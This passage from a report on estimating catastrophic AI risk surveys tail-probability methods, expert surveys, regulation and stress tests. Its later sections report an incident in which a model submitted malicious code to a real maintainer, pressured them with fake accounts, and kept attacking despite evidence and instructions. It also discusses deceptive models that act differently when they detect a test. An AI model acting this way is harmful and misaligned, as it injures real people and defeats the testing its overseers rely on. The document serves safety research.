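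The other ingredient is the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and that its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose each halving of consumption makes a unit four times as valuable, and the probability density for x halvings falls as x⁻¹¹. Eleven halvings are then 35% as likely as ten, but a unit is worth four times as much, so they add 1.4 times as much to its expected value. Each further halving adds more than the last, and the total is infinite. Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, society should therefore be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption now for one more guaranteed unit in the future. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite after any finite number of them.

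The main objection, which William Nordhaus developed in 2011, is that the infinite expected loss comes from the assumption about consumption near zero. That assumption implies that people would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, yet people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits such as a quicker journey. If extinction is a finite loss, however large, the expected loss is finite too.

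Weitzman had anticipated this and capped the loss, but the answer then depends on the cap. Suppose deaths in the worst disasters start at one million and follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5, capped at 8 billion. The average is about 180 million deaths. Some people think a future of vast suffering would be a hundred times as bad as everyone dying. Raising the cap to that level raises the average to the equivalent of 1.8 billion deaths.

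Nordhaus's objection works well if extinction is the worst possible loss. It is weaker for anyone who thinks that suffering can get worse without limit, a possibility that MacAskill and Assadi take seriously. But that person still could not use expected loss to choose between Programme A and Programme B if it were infinite under both.

### Estimating rare outputs without finding a trigger

An AI model is easier to study than a civilisation because researchers can run it millions of times. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of behaviour so rare that even millions of runs would not produce an example. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that should never propose anything that would cause large-scale harm. A second AI system, the catastrophe detector, reads each proposal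 and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The goal is to estimate how often the detector would output 1 when the assistant receives inputs from a given distribution.

The usual approach is adversarial training, where testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model until it handles them properly. Adversarial training doesn't help with inputs the testers can't find. A model might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

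The Center's alternative is to work out the probability from the model's structure. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if a proposal scores too high in 20 different respects at once. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody needs to see one to calculate it. For a real network, the simplest version of the method goes through the layers in order:

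1. Describe the inputs with a multivariate normal distribution.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the values that the first layer would produce from those inputs, and describe these values with a new normal distribution.
3. Repeat this for every layer, treating the detector as the last part of the network.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

The Center considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. First, it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function, calculates it again in the next layer, and checks whether the answers match. They always do, but the method treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. Second, the approximate distribution includes combinations of internal values that no input could produce. If a network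 checked its own consistency, it would never fail the check, but the method would predict failures. Excluding every impossible combination would tie the estimate to actual inputs, so the researchers would again have to search for a trigger.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods of this general kind on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) to come next in a sequence of random text. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of text. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

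Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that favour the rare output and then corrects for having oversampled them. The most sophisticated method that didn't search split the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombined the parts from different runs, making 4.3 billion artificial states out of 65,536 real ones. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search, because importance sampling, like adversarial training, works less well when triggers are hard to find.

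That weakness was partly hidden in their results. Their measure of error is infinite if a method gives a probability of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that can handle zeros. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no trigger and estimated zero. The recombination method never estimated zero, but its estimates were too high, most of all for the rarest events.

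Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each round, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method did better because it errs on the high side. Someone checking for catastrophes may reasonably prefer it, although estimates that are always too high could make a safe model look dangerous.

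The Alignment Research Center has since narrowed its goal to beating random sampling by understanding a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a detector that outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for all three conditions to occur together would take about 10¹⁸. An algorithm would use the explanation of the network's structure, which could be as long and unreadable as the network itself.

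So far the gains are in much simpler systems. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of small networks without running any inputs through them. In some cases their method had less than a hundredth of the error of sampling for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and a safety estimate would need to capture the structure that training creates, including any deceptive structure.

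### Forecasting from small tests to deployment

A developer may test a model on thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of the billions from the worst of the thousands. They rely on the fact that a query can be dangerous without producing a bad answer in the test. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000, one attempt will probably show nothing, but the query still has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful reply. The method works as follows:

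1. Measure this probability, p, for every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. A straight line means the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in queries, so p would be 1% for the most dangerous query in 10,000, 10% for the most dangerous in 100,000, and 32% for the most dangerous in a million.

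Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

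These figures are for the probability that a model produces one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. But none of the simulated deployments was more than a thousand times larger than its test, and the test queries always came from the same source as the deployment queries.

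Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used less convenient data, real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One cause is that the method assumes scores have an exponential tail, so it will underestimate the worst case if the true tail is heavier, as a Pareto tail is. A more basic cause is that the test may lack some rare kind of query. If one prompt in a hundred million can make a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. No method of extrapolation can correct for that. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the models themselves to make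 their worst behaviour easier to forecast.

Other researchers have made the inputs to such forecasts easier to obtain or more realistic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate p for a single query by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They also showed that checking only one answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but across 10,000 random attempts per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

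To make pre-release testing more realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. They leave the rarest risks to traditional stress tests. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic, which would be 30,000 cases in a billion conversations.

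### Frequency without severity

All of these methods estimate how often a model does something bad, but not how much harm would follow. The Alignment Research Center's detector has only two outputs. Angell and colleagues started with a judge that rates answers on a five-point scale, but counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful and lower scores as harmless. Jones and colleagues count replies that contain dangerous instructions, whether or not anyone could use them to kill people.

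*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to including severity. Its method estimates the probability that a reply exceeds any chosen level of severity, raising the level in stages much as Parulekar and Liu do. With as few as 200 model runs, it produced estimates for ten open models and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the paper measures severity by the length of the reply or, for the open models, by how repetitive it is, and long or repetitive replies mainly waste computing power. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often users will see such replies.

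The mathematics would work equally well with a scale of harm to people, but no such scale exists. A yes-or-no detector that flagged both extinction and the suffering-heavy future would fail to show the benefit of Programme B, just as a five-point severity scale does. A second detector that flagged only the suffering-heavy future would fix this, but its designers would have to decide in advance which behaviour leads to extinction and which leads to something worse.

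### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Researchers can't measure real-world harms over billions of test runs, so they ask experts. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues had the 272 experts divide their probability among the five levels of severity, over three rounds in late 2025. Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations", they still put all 24 risks above 5% and five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

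These numbers are hard to take literally. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. But the risks are not independent, and some overlap by design. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Overlap lowers the total, and people also tend to overestimate small probabilities when a survey makes them consider each one separately. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

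The definition of catastrophe adds to the difficulty. Its thresholds of a million deaths and 100 billion dollars equate a death with 100,000 dollars, while American regulators typically value preventing one at more than 10 million. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but would meet the financial threshold, because it did about 125 billion dollars of damage. Experts who were thinking of money may have been estimating the chance of a much milder event than those who were thinking of deaths.

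The study gives useful evidence about relative priorities. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competition 16.6%. A ranking by average severity alone would treat the two risks as equal. But the confidence intervals for these chances overlap, at 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 22% for competition. The intervals also reflect only variation among the experts, not the chance that the whole panel is wrong.

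Estimates can also stay far apart after discussion. After months of exchanging arguments in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while people with a strong forecasting record put it at 0.38%. Neither the tournament nor the Delphi study covered futures worse than extinction, so neither provides a figure to compare with the 0.5% in the running example.

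### Risk models and insurance losses

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have happened before. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this for American nuclear power stations by mapping the combinations of component failures that could lead to a disaster, giving each failure a probability and combining the probabilities. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to ask whether this method can work for AI. Their main doubt is that it requires people to list the ways a system can fail, and a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended environment can fail in ways nobody has listed.

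The probability of a disaster also depends on how failures are related. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 1% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in a million. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single cause disables all three, disaster is about a thousand times more likely. The same problem affects the Alignment Research Center's figure of 10⁻⁴⁰, and it is especially serious if an AI system is deliberately trying to get past the safeguards.

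Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for estimating AI risk. One works scenario by scenario, and the other uses Bayesian networks, which explicitly represent how the probability of each event depends on others. Bayesian networks can handle the common cause in this example, but they require probability estimates, and experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated ones. The workshop paper offers a research agenda instead of a solution. It also notes that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, with no systematic way to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare their importance.

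Insurers have a financial reason to estimate rare, large losses accurately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that insures AI systems, finds that the "upper bound of incident severity appears to be rising". Its examples range from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths in 2025. It also finds that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause many losses at once.

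This evidence concerns the worst incidents so far, not the average loss per incident, and it does not establish that the tail is getting heavier. The record loss tends to rise with the number of incidents even if nothing else changes. For a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1, ten times as many incidents lead to a record about eight times as large. According to Trout and colleagues, business spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, so one would expect the record to rise anyway. To tell whether a rising record reflects a heavier tail or just more incidents, insurers would need to compare loss sizes across many incidents. The report's recommendations to the industry include building a shared database that could make this possible.

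Trout and colleagues also doubt that past insurance claims can predict future ones, because AI systems change faster than insurers can collect data. For the largest risks, such as a loss of control over AI, they suggest catastrophe bonds, government guarantees and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. Even perfect insurance records would contain no direct evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to file a claim.

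### Severity in laws and company frameworks

Lawmakers have largely set a minimum level of harm rather than try to measure severity. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out when the company requires extra safeguards, has a higher minimum.

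| | Deaths | Financial damage | Damage equivalent to one death |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SB 53 | more than 50, including serious injuries | more than $1 billion | about $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework | thousands, including grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | about $100,000 |

SB 53 counts both a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of human extinction as catastrophic risks, and its definition does not require a developer to work harder on the second. A floor of 50 deaths is still sensible for deciding which risks a developer must assess and report, since people can usually tell whether a plausible disaster would kill more than 50 people without estimating how many more. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by asking developers to model systemic risks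 with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

Regulators of dangerous industrial sites often use limits that tighten as the death toll rises. A Dutch guideline for sites such as chemical plants allows an accident with at least 10 deaths a probability of one in 100,000 per year. For at least 100 deaths the limit is one in 10 million, and for at least 1,000 it is one in a billion. As a formula:

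P(N or more deaths in a year) ≤ 0.001/N²

The Dutch guideline requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Hong Kong's guideline requires it to be only ten times less likely. Both limits have the shape of a Pareto tail. The Dutch limit has an index of 2, so the largest accidents add little to the expected number of deaths. Hong Kong's has an index of 1, so accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people can add as much as accidents that kill 10 to 100.

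Applying such a limit to the running example reverses the result of using a floor. Suppose a regulator allows a 10% chance of a loss of 100 or more. Under this rule alone, all three options are acceptable, and Programme A is the safest, with a 6.1% chance of such a loss. If the regulator adds a Dutch-style limit, the probability of a loss of 1,000 can be at most 0.1%. The baseline fails at 0.5%, Programme A fails at 0.6%, and Programme B passes at exactly 0.1%. A limit like Hong Kong's raises the maximum to 1%, so all three pass again.

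The steeper limit matches the priorities of people who worry most about the worst outcomes, but it is very hard to enforce. Extending the Dutch formula to 8 billion deaths would limit the chance of human extinction to about one in 10²³ per year. So far, researchers have checked their estimates of rare model outputs only down to probabilities of about one in a billion, and only for single-word outputs from models with four layers or fewer.

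## Designing stress tests for severe outcomes

A stress test estimates how bad things would get in a chosen severe scenario. It does not require knowing how likely the scenario is, which makes it attractive for AI catastrophes, whose probabilities are very uncertain.

In the running example, suppose the funder has no idea how likely each disaster is but does know what each programme would do about it. Programme A prevents half of the contained failures and about two-fifths of the extinctions. As before, its extra near misses happen in cases that would otherwise have ended in extinction. The average losses are then:

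| Outcome if the funder does nothing | Loss | With Programme A | With Programme B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contained failure | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Extinction | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Suffering-heavy future | 1,000 | 1,000 | 280 |

Programme B's advantage in the last row is large and would be the same if the suffering-heavy future were ten times as likely. A does better in the other two rows, so the table alone is not enough to choose between them. If the other probabilities stay as they were, B has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of the suffering-heavy future is above 0.56%, so the funder only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

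### A regulator's fixed scenario

Bank regulators usually write stress-test scenarios themselves. They specify shocks to unemployment, property prices and other risk factors, then calculate how the shocks would spread through a bank's portfolio or a network of banks. According to *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026), the central difficulty is that a useful scenario must be both severe and plausible.

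In 2025, the Federal Reserve tested 22 large American banks against a hypothetical recession in which unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by a third and commercial property prices fell by 30%. Together the banks would have lost about $550 billion, but all would have stayed above their minimum capital requirements. Because every bank faces the same recession, the results are easy to compare.

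A weakness of stress tests is that the next crisis may not resemble the scenario. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The test measured whether banks could absorb losses, but Dexia's immediate problem was that other institutions stopped lending to it.

Banks can also prepare for the test instead of for a crisis, and this is easier if they know how the regulator calculates losses. Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in 2024 over the secrecy of its models. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on the scenarios before each test. Michael Barr, a member of its board, opposed the plan, warning that it would weaken the tests. In February 2026 the board froze test-based capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first. The problem is worse for tests of AI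 models, because a developer can train a model on a published test.

### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

Instead of choosing one scenario, a risk manager can define a set of plausible scenarios and search it for the largest loss. The economist Gerold Studer introduced this measure, called maximum loss, in 1997. *Risk Measure Estimation On Fiegarch Processes* (2013) points out that it identifies the scenario that causes the loss as well as the size of the loss. (It is a simple case of the theorem that every coherent measure is a worst case over some set of models.)

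Thomas Breuer and co-authors developed the approach in 2009. Their plausibility constraint limits how far a scenario can be from the average one:

worst loss = max L(r), over all r with √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)) ≤ h

Here r is a list of values for the risk factors, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how they move together. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance. With one risk factor, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, changes that usually happen together give a smaller distance than equally large changes that rarely do.

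One way to choose the limit h, used in *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018), is to make the permitted scenarios cover a stated share of the probability, such as 99%. For example, suppose a loss equals 3x + 4y, where x and y are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 99% limit is then h = 3.03. The worst permitted scenario is x = 1.82 and y = 2.43, with a loss of 15.2.

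Setting h this way lets irrelevant risk factors raise the worst loss. If the bank adds eight more risk factors to its model, none of which affects the loss, covering 99% of the probability in ten dimensions takes a limit of 4.82. The worst loss then rises to 24.1, although the bank's position hasn't changed. Breuer identified this problem himself. Fixing h directly avoids it, but then someone has to justify the number.

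A deeper objection is that the averages and covariances come from past data, and risk factors often move together more in a crisis than they did before it. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (2020) suggests judging plausibility with a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, but this still requires data, and no one has a covariance matrix for AI takeovers. An AI researcher can still search a set of plausible scenarios, but has to define the set by judgement.

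### Starting from ruin

A reverse stress test starts from a disastrous outcome and looks for the most plausible way to get there. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010. Mathematically, the bank fixes the loss and minimises the distance, instead of fixing the distance and maximising the loss. If a loss of 20 would ruin the bank in the example above, the nearest ruinous scenario is x = 2.4 and y = 3.2, at a distance of 4.

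*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) applies reverse stress testing to a lender exposed to geopolitical and economic shocks. It finds the most plausible combination of shocks that would leave the lender with too little capital. It then collects similar combinations, which is useful because a single scenario looks more exact than it is.

The distance can be a misleading guide to probability. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) measures a scenario's plausibility by the probability of an outcome no more extreme than it. In the example, about one outcome in 3,000 is more extreme than the ruinous scenario, but only about one in 32,000 causes a loss of 20 or more, because most of the more extreme outcomes lie in harmless directions.

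The method can also miss a different cause of ruin. A bank that looks only near its most plausible recession will not find the fraud that could bankrupt it, even if the fraud is almost as likely. Like value at risk, the basic version also does not measure how far a loss exceeds the threshold. It treats a scenario that barely ruins the bank the same as one that collapses the whole banking system, so anyone who cares about severity has to repeat it with higher thresholds.

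### Expected, stressed and tail loss in R-BED

*R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) proposes a framework, Risk-Based Evaluability Design, for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The framework gives separate roles to averages, stress tests and tail measures. It covers the whole system that an organisation would use, including the model's tools, permissions and safeguards.

The expected loss from a failure is the probability that it occurs, times the probability that it gets past the safeguards and causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. Srivastava separately calculates harm from misuse and from a system working as intended, because neither requires a failure.

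Stressed loss is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. The organisation must list the scenario's assumptions but need not give its probability. A low expected loss cannot make up for a missing stress test. Unless the organisation has assessed at least one severe scenario for every high-consequence harm, its claim that it can withstand such a scenario stays unresolved, and the rules do not allow unrestricted deployment.

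An organisation may report tail measures, such as expected shortfall, only if it has a defensible distribution of losses. Otherwise it must report its stress scenarios and any limits it can prove. A real funder in the running example's position would therefore report the loss of 1,000 and the assumptions behind it, but not the expected shortfall of 550, which depends on a guess of 0.5%.

One of these limits applies when a test finds nothing. If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at confidence level c is:

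upper limit = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, 299 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 such trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, both could fail together up to 10% of the time, because their failures may not be independent.

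Srivastava does not claim that the framework leads to better decisions, and nobody has tested whether it does. An organisation could follow every rule and still deploy a dangerous system if its tests were poor.

The rule against invented tail figures is sensible for reports, because readers may take such figures as more precise than they are. But funders still have to judge probabilities. A funder who chooses Programme A to minimise expected loss implicitly assumes that the chance of the suffering-heavy future is below 0.56%.

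### Three severe tests of AI models

Researchers already test AI models under severe conditions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studies how dangerous an attacker could make one of OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested hacking ability. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers replayed a real incident.

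| | Wallace and colleagues | AISI's cyber range | Järviniemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe condition | An expert attacker retrains the model | A hacking task with cyber safeguards off | A long hacking task with cyber safeguards off |
| Opposition | None | A hardened network but no active defenders | Evidence that the target is a real person |
| What the score measures | Knowledge and hacking skill | Control of the network | Willingness to attack |
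| Harm to people | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

#### Worst-case misuse

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. The released version refuses many dangerous requests, and it scored zero on one biology test only because it refused to answer. Testing only that version would have revealed little about what an attacker could do with the model.

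Wallace and colleagues therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model until it almost never refused, then trained it further in biology and hacking. This is a search for the worst loss in a plausible set, where the attacker's skills and budget determine what is plausible.

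The retrained model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model available at the time, on every internal biology test except one, where it was a point ahead. It was about level with o3 on external tests, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. Human experts were still better at finding errors in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

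Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. Judging a release by what it adds to existing models can also let the total danger rise a great deal, because ten releases in a row can all pass if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

The study also tested only the training methods of 2025. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so later attackers can apply better methods to it. The study can help decide whether a model crosses a threshold, but nobody knows how to convert a score on a biology test into a number of deaths.

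#### A hardened network

AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier networks of this kind contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not. The results come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
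|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

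The missing security team matters because hiding from defenders is a separate skill. In separate tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into Irregular's fully hardened targets. The large improvement on Zero Energy may therefore overstate how much more damage the newer models could do to a company whose staff are watching the network.

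Even so, this is strong evidence that an attacker with such a model would no longer need a team of experts to break into a fairly secure network. The severity would depend on what the network controls, since the same break-in could expose some emails at one company and shut down a power station at another.

Zero Energy is also now too easy to be a good measure of further progress. The two models that succeeded can still be compared by time and cost, but the test cannot show the hardest network either could defeat.

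#### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) later confirmed that no real-world harm resulted.

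Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. A model working on a long task relies on a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

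After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people.

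The researchers then built 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or lower for the other four models. Some of the low rates may reflect a lack of ability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason given in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, so more capable versions might attack more often.

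Like a reverse stress test, this study starts from a harmful event and investigates what would have prevented it. Its evidence about severity is indirect because the researchers recorded how far each attack progressed, from investigating a target to delivering the code, but not how much damage the code would have done. Still, if a clear warning doesn't reliably stop a model, people planning for severe failures should not count on warnings as a safeguard.

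### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the test can overstate or understate the risk. The model may attack more readily than it would in reality if it infers that its surroundings are fake, or hold back if it infers that its behaviour is being checked.

Both problems affect the 100 scenarios. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% may be too high. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models are better aligned or better at recognizing the test. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has concluded that nothing is real, since Mythos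 5 concluded that a real person was not real.

Developers can look for this awareness inside a model as well as in its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's internal measurements of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a significant choice in 43% of test transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three slightly older models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

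A test with no failures is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a model produces no failures in 299 trials, which would normally show that the failure rate is below 1%. If it recognised 90% of the trials as tests and behaved well only for that reason, only about 30 trials provide evidence, and the failure rate could be almost 10%.

This limitation is probably worst for the most severe scenarios. A request to fix some software could easily be real, but an opportunity to take control of a country's power grid would look suspicious to any capable model. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in reality.

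More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. AISI had given models internet access in July because real attackers have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of the models and tighter controls on internet access. These precautions are sensible, but restricting access may make it easier for a model to tell that it is in a test.

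### Disasters that no one can test

Testers tend to choose scenarios that they can build and score. Hacking is easy to score because a computer can check whether the model obtained a secret file. AISI started with ready-made hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic and did not represent defensive monitoring well. AISI then built its own networks, but the hardest, Zero Energy, lasted only one round of testing before two models solved it. The number of good cyber tests is therefore poor evidence that cyberattacks are the most severe risk.

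A full test of a future full of suffering would require beings that can suffer, so it would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Testers could use simulated characters that cannot suffer to study a model's decisions, but not the severity of the result. A model might also treat such characters differently if it had information that they felt nothing. Researchers can test for some factors that could contribute to these futures, such as malicious traits in models, but not for an outcome that depends on the behaviour of whole societies over a long time.

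A reverse stress test on paper avoids the ethical problem. The scores in the following example are invented. The ruinous outcome is a suffering-heavy future with a loss of at least 1,000. Each condition gets a score for how far it is from the present: 0 if it is already true, 1 if current trends would lead to it, 2 if it needs one major change, and 3 if it needs several.

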